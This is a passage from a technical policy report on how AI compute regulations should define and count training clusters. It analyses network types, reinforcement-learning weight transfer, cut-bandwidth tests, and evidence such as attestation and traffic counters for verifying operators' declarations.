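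Single-network designs are still in use. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes a Swiss national supercomputer in which one "high-speed fabric" joins 10,752 GH200 accelerators and several other kinds of processor. *Apertus* (2025), a report on language models trained there, gives a rate of 200 Gb/s per accelerator and describes the machine's resources, presumably including storage, as endpoints on a global network.

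Huawei currently keeps its networks separate but would like to merge them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes three planes. The UB plane is the scale-up network for the 384 accelerators. The RDMA plane, which uses RoCE, is the back-end fabric, and only accelerators connect to it. The VPC (virtual private cloud) plane carries front-end, storage and management traffic, and each eight-accelerator server connects to it through one network card.

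Huawei's engineers argue that the VPC plane could carry the RDMA plane's traffic. Tensor and expert parallelism mostly stay inside the 384-accelerator domain, so the traffic between domains comes mainly from data and pipeline parallelism, which need much less bandwidth. The engineers conclude that the VPC network "can adequately meet" this demand for most AI workloads if the software combines gradients within each domain first and overlaps communication with computation. This conclusion rests on design reasoning rather than measurement, but it agrees with the earlier arithmetic for GB300 racks. It also suggests that an exemption for front-end networks will become harder to defend as scale-up domains grow. If Huawei merged the two planes and the rule exempted the merged network, the rule would count no cluster of these machines as larger than 384 accelerators.

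NVIDIA takes a different view of front-end networks. Its reference design for the HGX B300, a server with eight accelerators, makes the back-end fabric optional at an inference site, as the GB300 design does. NVIDIA says that a site without a back-end can't be used for training unless the operator adds one later, possibly with significant downtime. This is reasonable for large models, because they have to spread over several servers and their internal traffic would also cross the front-end. Two 400 Gb/s front-end ports serve all eight accelerators in an HGX B300, while in a GB300 tray they serve only four. But the claim is too strong in general, since DeepSeek trained with a quarter of the HGX B300's port speed per accelerator. NVIDIA itself merges the back-end fabric with the front-end and storage network in its smaller HGX B300 configurations, as it does in the two-rack GB300.

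Many operators, including Meta, still keep these networks physically separate. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 servers and 504 B200 accelerators with InfiniBand for computation, a 200 Gb/s RoCE network for storage and a separate Ethernet network for management. Exempting the storage network would not change the count for a cluster like this, because the InfiniBand fabric already connects all 504 accelerators.

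| Design | Accelerators and servers | Port speed | Traffic on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-Flyer 2 (historical) | 10,000 in about 1,250 | 200 Gb/s per server | training and storage |
| Alps | 10,752 in 2,688 | 200 Gb/s per accelerator | training, presumably storage |
| CloudMatrix384, VPC plane | 384 in 48 | one network card per server | front-end, storage and management |
| HGX B300, front-end and storage network | eight per server | 2 × 400 Gb/s per server | also training in smaller configurations |
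| B200 cluster in *From Detection to Recovery*, storage network | 504 in 63 | 200 Gb/s | storage only |

### Two fabrics that share storage

Storage can also connect accelerators on separate back-end fabrics. DeepSeek divided Fire-Flyer 2 into two zones of about 600 servers each and ran only a few links between them. When a job needs both zones, the scheduler arranges the work so that only one pair of servers communicates across the boundary. At 200 Gb/s, one server can send all the gradients of a 16-billion-parameter model to the other in 1.3 seconds.

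The storage servers connect the zones with much more bandwidth. Each of the 180 servers has one 200 Gb/s port in each zone, for a total of 36 Tb/s per zone. DeepSeek connected them this way so that both zones could read the same files, but accelerators can write gradients to a file as easily as they can write a saved model. An inspector who followed only the cables between switches would miss this path, because it runs through servers.

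The 504-accelerator cluster gives a sense of how fast such a path could be. Its storage system can take in 250 GB/s and deliver 700 GB/s. Suppose the operator split the InfiniBand fabric into two unconnected halves but left the storage shared. To train a model with 671 billion parameters, each half would write 1.342 TB of gradients per step and read the other half's:

2 × 1.342 TB ÷ 250 GB/s = 10.7 seconds to write

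2 × 1.342 TB ÷ 700 GB/s = 3.8 seconds to read

If a step takes ten seconds of computation, the two halves would train at about 40 percent of full speed, or somewhat less with the delays of a real file system. A rule that measures the bandwidth between two groups of accelerators therefore has to include routes through shared storage.

### Weight transfer in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, such as repairing faulty software, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), from the company Prime Intellect, describes a common layout. Some accelerators only run inference to generate attempts, while others compute updates to the model's weights, or parameters. After each update, the generating accelerators pause briefly to load the new weights and then continue. They can start another attempt without waiting for the newest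 weights. The software discards attempts that span too many versions of the weights, so the delay has a limit, but a far looser one than for gradient synchronization.

The weights of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 take up the same 10.7 terabits as its gradients. Sending one copy every ten minutes requires

10.7 Tb ÷ 600 s = 18 Gb/s

A link of that speed falls below the thresholds in the draft treaty and all three US texts. Each site needs only one copy, because its accelerators can pass it to one another.

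Measurements from a real run give an even lower rate. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) describes training a 125-billion-parameter model to do software engineering on four servers with eight B200 accelerators each. One server computed updates and three generated attempts. Each server had eight 400 Gb/s connections through EFA, Amazon's cloud network adapter. The training server sent out about 260 GB of weights per update, which took 18.6 seconds on average. Most of that time went into gathering, converting and loading the weights; the network could have delivered a copy to a server in 0.7 seconds. Averaged over the full 22.4-minute iteration, each copy needed 1.5 Gb/s, about 1/2,000 of the installed 3,200 Gb/s. Over a single 25 Gb/s link, one copy would take 83 seconds, or 6 percent of the iteration.

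The generating servers held 24 of the 32 accelerators in this run. The training server still spent a quarter of its time waiting for attempts, so generation limited the speed of the run. If a rule left out the accelerators that generate attempts, the declared cluster would have eight accelerators instead of 32.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger run by Cursor, which makes a coding assistant. The run used accelerators in three regions across two continents to train a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. At every step, the training cluster uploaded the changes in the weights to a shared folder in Amazon's S3 cloud storage. Inference clusters in the US and Europe downloaded the changes and reconstructed the model. They needed no direct connection to the training cluster, and another company, Fireworks AI, ran the inference. If only the training cluster's operator filed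 a declaration, it could therefore be accurate and still omit much of the hardware used in the run.

The uploads were small because each step of reinforcement learning changes the weights very little. Two-byte numbers are too coarse to record most of these changes, so most stored values stay the same after rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) presents a method that sends only the values that changed, giving the receiver an exact copy of the new weights from about 1/79 of the data. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) claims a reduction of about a hundredfold, also without loss. Cursor reports that its changes compressed to "a handful of gigabytes".

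| Weight transfer | Data per copy | Interval | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 671 billion parameters, all weights | 1,342 GB | 10 minutes, assumed | 18 Gb/s |
| Yao and He's run, all weights | 260 GB | 22.4 minutes, measured | 1.5 Gb/s |
| 671 billion parameters, changed values only | 17 GB | 10 minutes, assumed | 0.23 Gb/s |
| Composer 2, if a handful is 5 GB | 5 GB | 10 minutes, assumed | 0.07 Gb/s |

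*ROSE* (2026) tested how well these transfers tolerate a slow link by throttling the connection between two clusters from 200 Gb/s to 1 Gb/s while updating a 32-billion-parameter model. Sending all the weights took 96 seconds at 200 Gb/s and 584 seconds at 1 Gb/s. Sending only the changed values took between 21 and 89 seconds. At 1 Gb/s, even the full transfer would fit comfortably into an iteration as long as Yao and He's.

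Operators use faster links where they have them. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports updating trillion-parameter models in 1.3 seconds over RDMA, from 256 training accelerators to 128 generating ones, where other software can take minutes. *WeightBridge* (2026) argues that weight transfer is becoming more of a bottleneck, partly because parameter counts are growing faster than computation per token. Returning the attempts also takes bandwidth. In Yao and He's run, the generating servers sent back a record of which experts had processed each token, about 37 GB per batch, because training works less well if the two sides choose different experts. Under the 1 MB/s cap proposed for separating inference from training, Cursor's 5 GB would take 83 minutes to send, and a 37 GB record would take about ten hours. An operator under such a cap would have to compress the record heavily or do without it.

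A counting test based on links can't sensibly include this traffic, because any bandwidth threshold low enough to catch it would also count ordinary internet connections. The training and inference machines also depend on each other less than accelerators that share gradients do. *WeightBridge* notes that training workers need strict synchronization while inference engines can run independently, and in *RLBoost* (2025) each generating machine fetches new weights on its own, without holding up the others. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a run of this kind with inference workers around the world.

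A separate reporting duty would work better. The developer of a reinforcement-learning run would list every group of accelerators that repeatedly receives new weights from the run and returns attempts to it, regardless of the group's location or owner. Customers who only download a finished model would not be listed, because they return no attempts. The draft treaty's condition "networked to perform workloads together" would also cover the listed groups, but a duty based on the exchange of weights and attempts is easier to check against the developer's records.

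### Three ways to treat front-end and storage links

Exempting front-end and storage networks entirely is the simplest rule. Nobody has to measure anything, and in a conventional cluster the back-end fabric already joins the accelerators. But the exemption fails for designs like Fire-Flyer 2, where the storage network is also the training network. A drafter could fix that by always counting the fastest network that leaves the scale-up domain, whatever the operator calls it. That would cover Fire-Flyer 2, a merged Huawei network and a hall with no back-end fabric. It would still miss two halls that have their own back-end fabrics and train together over the front-end network, as Google does across sites with Jupiter. An operator could also deliberately move traffic to the exempt network.

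Another option is to exempt these links if their bandwidth is below a cap. The cap would have to be low and apply to the total bandwidth between two groups of accelerators, including routes through storage. At 1.1 Tb/s, two halls could still train a model of DeepSeek-R1's size at half speed or better. At 100 Gb/s, exchanging gradients takes 107 seconds, and training runs at less than a tenth of full speed unless the operator uses a low-communication method such as DiLoCo.

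Few large halls would meet such a cap unless they were designed to. A hall of 10,000 accelerators built to NVIDIA's minimum of 25 Gb/s each would have 250 Tb/s at its edge, 2,500 times the cap. But that capacity mainly serves storage and users, and the operator doesn't need all of it between halls. If each hall had its own storage, 100 Gb/s would still be enough to move a petabyte between halls in about 22 hours. An operator who plans for the cap could therefore work within it, though complying would be expensive for one who has already built a shared storage system.

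The third treatment is to count the links unless the operator shows that they can't carry gradient synchronization. This differs from an exemption with a cap mostly when the records are incomplete. Under the exemption, the operator decides that a link qualifies, and an official who disagrees has to prove otherwise. The presumption instead counts any undocumented link, which puts the burden of proof on the operator, who knows the wiring and can produce the plans.

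To rebut the presumption, an operator should have to show a physical bottleneck, such as a small number of ports between two halls with no shared storage to get around it. The absence of RDMA should not be enough, because Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained models across an ordinary Ethernet link without it. A speed limit set in software should not be enough either, because the operator can lift it.

The main objection to this test is that many cloud regions would fail it and count as single clusters. This objection is weaker because only accelerators count toward the total, and they could train together where the links between buildings are fast enough. But the merged total still describes a region poorly when hundreds of customers rent machines there for unrelated work. The declaration should therefore also list each back-end fabric separately for verifiers and give the bandwidth between them.

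The presumption is the best of the three treatments for a rule that requires operators to register large clusters, with a cap on total bandwidth as the standard way to rebut it. Registering a cluster unnecessarily creates some paperwork for the operator, while an exemption could leave out a cluster that trains across several halls. If a large total triggers expensive duties, such as permanent inspectors, a drafter might count front-end links only for registration and base the expensive duties on the back-end fabric, or on the front-end where no separate back-end exists.

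### The management network

A rule can usually leave out the management network. Even if a GB300 rack's management ports could carry gradients at their full combined rate of 54 Gb/s, racks training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would need 6.6 minutes per step to combine their gradients, and the accelerators would be idle about 98 percent of the time. In practice the rate would be lower, because the ports don't connect to the accelerators. The management network could in principle deliver new weights for reinforcement learning, but an internet connection could do the same.

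The exemption needs a careful definition because operators use "management" for two different networks. NVIDIA calls the slow, isolated one "out-of-band" management. "In-band" management, which includes installing software on the servers, runs over the same 400 Gb/s ports as storage. Huawei's VPC plane also carries management traffic. A rule exempting "management networks" could therefore exempt the whole front-end. The rule should instead exempt ports of up to 1 Gb/s that connect only to equipment controllers and to the management ports of switches and network cards. Those ports must also be on a network physically separate from the one the cluster's users can reach.

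## Choosing a counting test and applying it to one site

A rule that presumes front-end links count still needs a counting test, which sets out what an operator must show to have two groups of accelerators counted separately. The test can be based on the name of the network between the groups, the speed of a single link, the cut bandwidth, the groups' location, or the jobs they run together. These tests can give different answers at the same site, so the choice of test can determine whether the operator has to report anything.

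### Two halls near the threshold

Take an invented operator with two halls in separate buildings on one campus. Each hall has 160 GB300 racks, or 11,520 GPUs, with its own storage and its own back-end fabric. No back-end cable runs between the halls. They share a front-end network that can carry 50 Gb/s per GPU from one hall to the other:

11,520 × 50 Gb/s = 576,000 Gb/s, or 576 Tb/s

This rate is realistic for the hardware. NVIDIA lists 18 dual-port front-end cards at 200 Gb/s for the DGX GB300, its ready-built version of the rack. With one port in use per card, that comes to 50 Gb/s per GPU.

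If the rule applies above 10^20 operations per second without sparsity, as in the Commerce proposal, the number format determines whether the boundary between the halls matters.

| Number format | Operations per second per GPU | One hall | Both halls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.5 × 10^15 | 2.9 × 10^19 | 5.8 × 10^19 |
| 8-bit | 5 × 10^15 | 5.8 × 10^19 | 1.15 × 10^20 |
| 4-bit | 15 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^20 | 3.5 × 10^20 |

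At 16 bits, even the two halls together stay below the threshold. At 4 bits, for which NVIDIA lists 15 × 10^15 per GPU without sparsity, each hall exceeds it alone. The choice of counting test changes the outcome only at 8 bits, so the rest of the example uses that format.

NVIDIA's documents conflict on the 8-bit figure. Its product page lists 720 × 10^15 operations per second for a rack, or 10 × 10^15 per GPU. A footnote in NVIDIA's preliminary data sheet, which a reseller has copied, says such figures include sparsity unless otherwise noted, so the rate without sparsity is half that, or 5 × 10^15 per GPU. Wccftech, a hardware news site, gives the same rate. But the DGX GB300 page labels the 720 × 10^15 figure "without sparsity", which would put each hall above the threshold by itself. That label is probably a mistake, but an official could cite it in good faith. A rule should fix the number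 format and list the rate of each accelerator model in an annex.

### What each test needs and where it goes wrong

| Test | Data the verifier needs | What it misses | What it counts wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network name | the operator's network plans | training over a network with another name | networks that carry no training |
| Speed of a single link | port speeds | many slower links in parallel | huge halls joined by one fast link |
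| Cut bandwidth | a map of all links between the groups | training methods that communicate very little | capacity that other work needs |
| Location | addresses and site plans | training across sites | unrelated tenants in one building |
| Joint use | job records or the operator's word | capacity not yet used, and unreported jobs | groups that shared one job and have since separated |

The terminology draft by Calabria and colleagues covers only Ethernet, so it defines an "AI fabric" as a dedicated Ethernet network. A rule that borrowed this definition could exclude far more than its drafter intended. For example, an operator who bought the InfiniBand version of NVIDIA's back-end fabric would have no AI fabric under the rule.

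A link-speed test fails on some of the largest training networks. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes MRC, a protocol that spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths. MRC lets an operator split an 800 Gb/s network interface into, for example, eight 100 Gb/s links, each to a separate plane. About 131,000 GPUs can then connect through two layers of switches, instead of the three or four that a conventional network needs. OpenAI uses MRC on all its largest GB200 supercomputers, and *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* reports that clusters running MRC have produced models for ChatGPT. If such a cluster uses the eight-way split, none of its back-end links is faster than 100 Gb/s. Executive Order 14110 required "over 100 Gbit/s", so an operator who applied that threshold to each link separately would find no cluster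 larger than a rack.

Joint use is closest to what most regulators want to know, but establishing it depends heavily on the operator's records. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that if a verifier doesn't know which devices belong to a cluster, the operator can report selectively. Use also changes too quickly for any reporting schedule to keep up.

### Cut bandwidth on a small network

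*ForestColl* (2024) and similar research on communication between accelerators treat a network as a graph. In *ForestColl*, the points are accelerators and switches, and the lines between them are links, each with a capacity. Such a graph lets us define the cut bandwidth between two groups of accelerators exactly. Consider every boundary that has all of one group on one side and all of the other group on the other. Switches, and accelerators that belong to neither group, can be on either side. For each boundary, the links that cross it have a total capacity in one direction, and the cut bandwidth is the smallest of these totals.

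Suppose accelerators A1 and A2 each have an 800 Gb/s link to switch X, and B1 and B2 each have one to switch Y. A 400 Gb/s link joins X and Y. Each of the four accelerators also has a 50 Gb/s link to a front-end switch, Z.

| Switches on the same side as A1 and A2 | Links that cross the boundary | Total, Gb/s |
|---|---|---|
| none | A1 and A2 to X and Z | 1,700 |
| X | X to Y; A1 and A2 to Z | 500 |
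| X and Z | X to Y; Z to B1 and B2 | 500 |
| X, Y and Z | Y and Z to B1 and B2 | 1,700 |

The other four ways to place the switches give 1,700 or 3,700 Gb/s, so the cut bandwidth is 500 Gb/s. This is also the highest rate at which A1 and A2 together can send data to B1 and B2, with 400 Gb/s going through X and Y and 100 Gb/s through Z. If the operator removes the link between X and Y, 100 Gb/s remains, all on the front-end. The invented site has the same layout on a larger scale.

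A verifier can't try every boundary in a real network, because each additional switch doubles the number of boundaries. But the smallest cut always equals the largest possible flow, which standard algorithms compute efficiently. *MCCL* (2026), which describes a communication library for accelerators, uses maximum flows to find the cuts that limit a network. A verifier with a complete map of the links could therefore compute the cut bandwidth on an ordinary computer, though getting that map is much harder.

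Cut bandwidth sets a minimum time for gradient synchronization. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) proves that every piece of data has to cross any cut at least once in each direction. If one side adds up the gradients, the other side must send its values over and get the result back. If both sides add them up, each needs the other's values. Therefore:

time to combine gradients ≥ size of the gradients ÷ cut bandwidth

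Better routing can't beat this limit, although an operator can compress the gradients or exchange them less often. *On the Computation Rate of All-Reduce* (2026) derives a similar limit for any network. In the layouts it studies, networks can reach at least half of that limit, so cut bandwidth predicts the best possible exchange time to within a factor of two.

Calabria and colleagues define bisection bandwidth, a related engineering measure, as the smallest cut that divides a fabric into two equal halves. A rule shouldn't use it as a counting test, because if one hall is larger than the other, an equal split cuts through the larger hall instead of the weak link between the buildings.

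### The tests at three bandwidths

Suppose the operator had built a weaker connection between the halls, of either 10 Tb/s or 25 Gb/s. The table shows the number of clusters under each test. The cut-bandwidth limits of 100 Gb/s in total and 1 Gb/s per accelerator are illustrative.

| Test | 576 Tb/s | 10 Tb/s | 25 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name: only back-end fabrics count | two | two | two |
| Name: front-end networks count too | one | one | one |
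| Link speed over 300 Gb/s, with 400 Gb/s links | one | one | two |
| Link speed over 300 Gb/s, with 100 Gb/s links | two | two | two |
| Cut bandwidth over 100 Gb/s in total | one | one | two |
| Cut bandwidth over 1 Gb/s per accelerator | one | two | two |
| Location: one building | two | two | two |
| Location: one campus | one | one | one |
| Joint use: the halls train one model | one | one | one |
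| Joint use: the halls run separate jobs | two | two | two |

The operator must report a cluster of 1.15 × 10^20 operations per second if the site counts as one cluster, and nothing if it counts as two.

The tests based on a network's name, location or use give the same result at 576 Tb/s as at 25 Gb/s, although the first connection has 23,000 times the bandwidth. The link-speed test does respond to bandwidth, but it gives opposite results for two connections that both total 10 Tb/s, one with 25 links of 400 Gb/s and the other with 100 links of 100 Gb/s. Even a site with 400 Gb/s links between its halls could fall short of the Commerce threshold if its servers had DGX front-end ports, which run at 200 Gb/s.

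For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, exchanging gradients between the halls takes about 0.02 seconds at 576 Tb/s, 1.1 seconds at 10 Tb/s and seven minutes at 25 Gb/s. The 576 Tb/s is only a sixteenth of what each hall's accelerators can send into their back-end fabric, but that ratio doesn't stop the halls from training together, just as oversubscription doesn't stop accelerators on the same fabric from doing so.

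The limit of 100 Gb/s follows from a comparison between training in several halls and training in one. Suppose N equal halls compute for ten seconds per step. One hall alone would need 10 × N seconds for the same work, so joint training is faster only if the exchange takes less than 10 × (N − 1) seconds. For DeepSeek's gradients sent around a ring of halls, this requires:

bandwidth out of each hall > 2.1 Tb/s ÷ N

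The break-even point is 1.1 Tb/s for two halls and about 107 Gb/s for twenty. With a cap of 100 Gb/s, even twenty halls would gain nothing from training together by the ordinary method. The same comparison weakens the case for counting two halls joined by a single 400 Gb/s fibre, because together they could train at a quarter to a third of full speed, while one of them alone would reach half of full speed.

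Scher and Thiergart set a stricter goal for their bandwidth limits, such as making large training runs take 100 times longer. At ten seconds per step, that would allow only 11 Gb/s between the halls, so even the 25 Gb/s connection would count. Their goal makes sense for pods of about a hundred accelerators, because an operator would have to combine many of them for a large training run. It is stricter than necessary for two halls that can each train a large model alone.

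The cut-bandwidth test can still miss joint training at 25 Gb/s. If the operator used DiLoCo and exchanged updates only every 500 steps, waiting seven minutes at each exchange would add about 9 percent to the training time, though the loss of quality is uncertain.

### Why the two bandwidth limits disagree at 10 Tb/s

Dividing 10 Tb/s among 11,520 GPUs gives each one 0.87 Gb/s. That is a hundred times the limit of 100 Gb/s in total but below a limit of 1 Gb/s per accelerator, so the per-accelerator limit would treat the site as two clusters. If the halls were half as large with the same fibre between them, each GPU's share would be 1.74 Gb/s, and the same limit would count them as one cluster.

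The total is the better guide here because the size of the gradients depends on the model and not on the number of GPUs. *ForestColl* may seem to support the opposite view, since it finds the slowest cut by dividing the number of accelerators inside by the bandwidth that leaves. But that ratio compares different cuts in the same network. In its formula for an exchange where each of N accelerators sends an equal share of some data to all the others, the time is at least:

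(size of the data ÷ N) × accelerators inside the cut ÷ bandwidth out of the cut

With two equal halls, N/2 accelerators are inside the cut. N cancels, leaving only the data size and the total bandwidth.

There is still a reasonable argument for a per-accelerator limit, but it depends on the operator's choice of batch size and model. More GPUs finish the same batch sooner, so they have to exchange gradients more often. DeepSeek's 2,048 accelerators took 19.9 seconds to process a batch. If each GPU at this site is 2.5 times as fast, all 23,040 could process the same batch in about 0.7 seconds, and one hall alone could do it in about 1.4 seconds. At 10 Tb/s the exchange takes 1.1 seconds, so the second hall would help only if more than about a third of the exchange overlapped with computing. But the operator could choose larger batches, or a model that uses all its parameters for every token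 and so computes much longer per step, and a drafter can't assume that the operator will pick the settings that make the link least useful.

A limit on total bandwidth alone can miss a training network when the groups are small. Suppose a hall had no back-end fabric or NVLink between servers, and each server of four GPUs had a single 100 Gb/s port. No server's connection to the rest would exceed 100 Gb/s, so the operator could declare every server a separate cluster. Yet each GPU would have 25 Gb/s, the same bandwidth per GPU that DeepSeek used to train language models on Fire-Flyer 2. A rule should therefore treat two groups as separate only if the bandwidth between them is at most 100 Gb/s in total and at most 1 Gb/s per accelerator in the smaller group. Both limits would need review as models grow.

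### A chain with one slow link

Suppose the operator builds two more halls of the same size, so that four halls stand in a row:

A –10 Tb/s– B –25 Gb/s– C –10 Tb/s– D

If a rule merges all accelerators that a counted network connects, hall A is joined to hall D through B and C, and the four halls count as one cluster of 46,080 GPUs. Yet a model training across all four would wait seven minutes per step for data to cross the link between B and C. The US wording, "transitively connected", avoids merging the halls only if the official checks the speed of every link. An official who rates the front-end as "a 400 Gb/s network" because most of its ports run at that speed would merge all four.

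A bottleneck rule fixes the problem by counting each route at the speed of its slowest link and adding up the separate routes. It could read: "Two groups belong to the same cluster if the network can carry more than 100 Gb/s in total from one to the other." A and B then form one cluster, and C and D another. The second, per-accelerator limit works the same way.

Deleting slow links from the map and looking for gaps can miss a fast connection made of many slow links. Fifty 25 Gb/s links between B and C would together carry 1.25 Tb/s, well above the limit, though each link is below it. Calculating cut bandwidth catches this case and also finds detours. If the operator adds a 10 Tb/s link from A to D, data can travel from B to C through A and D, and all four halls form one cluster again.

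The bottleneck rule also makes it safe to merge groups along a chain. If A and B can exchange 10 Tb/s, and so can B and C, then A and C can exchange at least 10 Tb/s through B. Any boundary between A and C also separates B from one of them, so at least 10 Tb/s of capacity must cross it. This holds as long as the networks inside B are much faster than the links outside, which is true of a hall with a back-end fabric.

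### Presumption and rebuttal

The executive order joined its conditions with "and", and one of them was a single data center. If each building counted as its own data center, the two halls would not form one cluster, whatever the bandwidth between them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues joins co-location, bandwidth and joint use with "or", so if the whole campus counted as one location, the halls would form one cluster even with no cable between them. A gap in any one test can leave out a real cluster when the tests are joined with "and", while a mistake in any one can create a false cluster when they are joined with "or".

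A presumption starts with the broad answer and lets the operator correct it. A rule could combine the tests as follows:

- Accelerators in the same scale-up domain or on the same back-end fabric always count as one group.
- Groups that one operator controls count as one cluster if any other network connects them, except a management network that meets the narrow definition.
- The operator can separate two groups by showing a physical bottleneck that meets both bandwidth limits, including routes through shared storage.
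- Groups that train one model together count as one cluster at any bandwidth, for as long as the run lasts.

At 576 Tb/s or 10 Tb/s between the halls, the operator declares one cluster and doesn't need to provide evidence. At 25 Gb/s, the operator can count the halls separately and report neither, unless the halls are training one model with a method such as DiLoCo. Under this rule, evidence of joint use can merge groups, but evidence of separate use can't split them, because the operator could start a joint run the next day.

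Scher and Thiergart note that an operator can retrofit bandwidth limits through the networking equipment without replacing chips. An operator who finds the presumption too expensive could therefore rebuild the connection between the halls.

Existing drafts contain a legal presumption and a set of deadlines that a cluster rule could adapt. Under Article II of the draft treaty, unauthorized AI development that exceeds the treaty's limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, and the definition gives the developer no way to prove otherwise. The Commerce proposal in the Federal Register has no presumption, but its deadlines could serve for a rebuttal. A company would have 30 days to answer the government's questions, 14 days to complete an incomplete filing and seven days to answer follow-up questions, with extensions on request. A cluster rule could use the same steps and count the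 halls together until the operator's evidence is complete.

### The burden and the case for a simpler rule

BIS estimated that its proposal would take respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if 15 companies had to report. The estimate covered questions about models and security but not wiring maps, so a rebuttal would take additional hours.

The extra work should be modest for an operator with a real bottleneck, because the proof concerns only the links that leave a hall. A hall with 25 Gb/s of outgoing bandwidth has one such link, and a hall with 10 Tb/s has 25 if each carries 400 Gb/s. A hall with 576 Tb/s has 1,440, but its operator has no reason to attempt a rebuttal. An operator who does attempt one would also have to show that no other cables leave the hall, which probably means allowing an inspection.

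A full and current map of the network would be far more demanding. OpenAI says its training networks have millions of links, and that during training several have failed briefly every minute. A declaration of working links would be out of date by the time it was signed, so the rule should require declaring installed capacity. Large operators already need much of this information. In OpenAI's design, the sender specifies each packet's path and the switches follow tables that never change after setup, so the operator has to know how the switches connect.

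Cloud companies' sites almost certainly have more than 100 Gb/s between them, so the presumption would go beyond merging whole regions and put most of a company's accelerators into a single cluster. The government would then have to rely on the separate list of back-end fabrics.

The best argument for a simpler rule is that the exact boundary of a cluster rarely matters much. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives no precise definition of large-scale computing because a smaller cluster can typically do the same work as a slightly larger one in slightly more time. If the GPUs reach 40 percent of their 8-bit rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 25 days on both halls together and 50 days on one. A government worried about such a run therefore has reason to worry about either hall alone. It could lower the threshold to 5 × 10^19, which would make each hall reportable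 regardless of the link between them.

Lowering the threshold alone would not solve the problem, because the operator could stay under it by building four smaller halls. Counting all of an operator's accelerators on a campus would also prevent this, and an inspector could check the total without examining any network switches. This is probably the better choice for an agency that has no network engineers and only needs a simple register of large sites. However, it would miss training spread over several campuses and would count halls together even when they have no useful connection. The presumption is worth the extra work when a rule has to cover training across campuses, or when a cluster's size triggers a duty much heavier than reporting.

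## Evidence that shows which links exist and what they carry

An operator who wants two halls counted separately has to prove that only a narrow connection runs between them. Most of the evidence concerns links that exist: the operator's network map, signed device reports, traffic measurements, and the cables themselves. Showing that no other link exists is harder, and a verifier needs to know how much each kind of evidence helps.

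### Topology reports

Cloud companies already keep machine-readable maps of their networks, because the software that assigns jobs to accelerators needs data on which ones are close together. NVIDIA's *Network Transport and Fabric Visibility* requires partners that supply NVIDIA with GPU capacity to list the switches between each server and the core of the network, each with a stable, unique identifier. For machines such as the GB300, partners also have to give an identifier for the server's NVLink domain. The requirement covers the front-end, back-end and NVLink networks but not the management network.

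A verifier can draw a rough map from these lists. Two servers with the same NVLink identifier belong to one scale-up domain, and two servers whose back-end lists share a spine switch are on one back-end fabric. But NVIDIA doesn't ask for the number of cables or their speed. At the invented site with two halls, servers in both halls could list the same front-end core switch whether the bandwidth between the halls was 25 Gb/s or 576 Tb/s. A verifier therefore can't use the lists to decide whether a site meets a test based on cut bandwidth.

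The list may not describe real equipment either. NVIDIA allows a "switch" in the list to be a physical switch or a "logical connectivity domain", so an operator could give fifty switches a single identifier. That is good enough for scheduling jobs, but an inspector couldn't match the list to the physical switches in the hall.

The operator produces the report, and NVIDIA doesn't require a signature. In its manual of requirements for AI clouds, NVIDIA (2026) labels both items as ones its test suite can't check or won't check for now. The manual sets terms for NVIDIA's suppliers. NVIDIA also offers it to the industry as a reference, but other operators may use quite different formats. A rule could adopt the format if it required physical switches only, added the number and speed of the links at each step, and made the operator sign the result.

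Management software has the same weakness. NVIDIA's UFM, for example, shows operators their network in detail. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* expresses doubt that a regulator could rely on such software without giving operators easy ways to tamper with it. Data centers also mix equipment from several makers, each with its own tools.

### What a device can sign

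Reports signed by the devices depend less on the operator's honesty. Each report identifies the device's firmware by a hash, a short fingerprint that the verifier compares with the hashes the maker has published for approved versions. The verifier also sends a random number for the device to sign along with the hash, which stops the operator from replaying an old report.

Two standards cover this exchange. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry body DMTF, defines the messages that one component uses to request another's certificate and signed measurements. The Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation procedures (RATS) defines the roles: a device supplies evidence, a verifier appraises it, and someone else, such as a regulator, may rely on the result. NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have been able to sign such reports since the H100. Support in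 switches, network cards and data processing units (DPUs, network cards with their own processors, such as BlueField) depends on the model and firmware, so a declaration form should record whether each part number supports signed reports.

NVIDIA requires its partners to use signed firmware and attest it when a machine starts. This rule is meant to return a machine to a known good state between customers. Every platform also needs a TPM 2.0, a security chip that holds keys and can record which software the server started with. An outside verifier would have to collect new reports, using its own random numbers.

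A firmware report shows that a genuine network card is running approved software. It doesn't show what is at the other end of the cable unless the maker adds a field for that, so the report would be the same whether the cable led to a leaf switch in the same hall or to a router serving another site. The report doesn't prove where the card is either, because the operator could forward the verifier's request to a card in another building.

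Devices could sign their connections too. A network card would send a random number out of a port, and the switch at the other end would sign it along with its own identity and port number. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a related scheme in which each accelerator checks its partner's cryptographic identity before exchanging data. But a server can list only its own network interfaces, and a switch only the equipment plugged into it, so a verifier would have to assemble the map from thousands of signed lists of neighbours. An operator could also put a simple repeater or switch in the middle of a link, and it would pass the signed messages along without appearing in either device's list.

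### Traffic counters

Network cards and switches count the bytes that pass through their ports. NVIDIA wants partners to deliver such measurements, preferably within 120 seconds, for the front-end, back-end and management networks, the NVLink switches and the servers' own network cards. Unlike the topology lists, these measurements cover the management network. A verifier can find mistakes by comparing the counts at the two ends of a link, since the bytes that leave one port should arrive at the other. However, an operator who controls both ends can falsify both counts.

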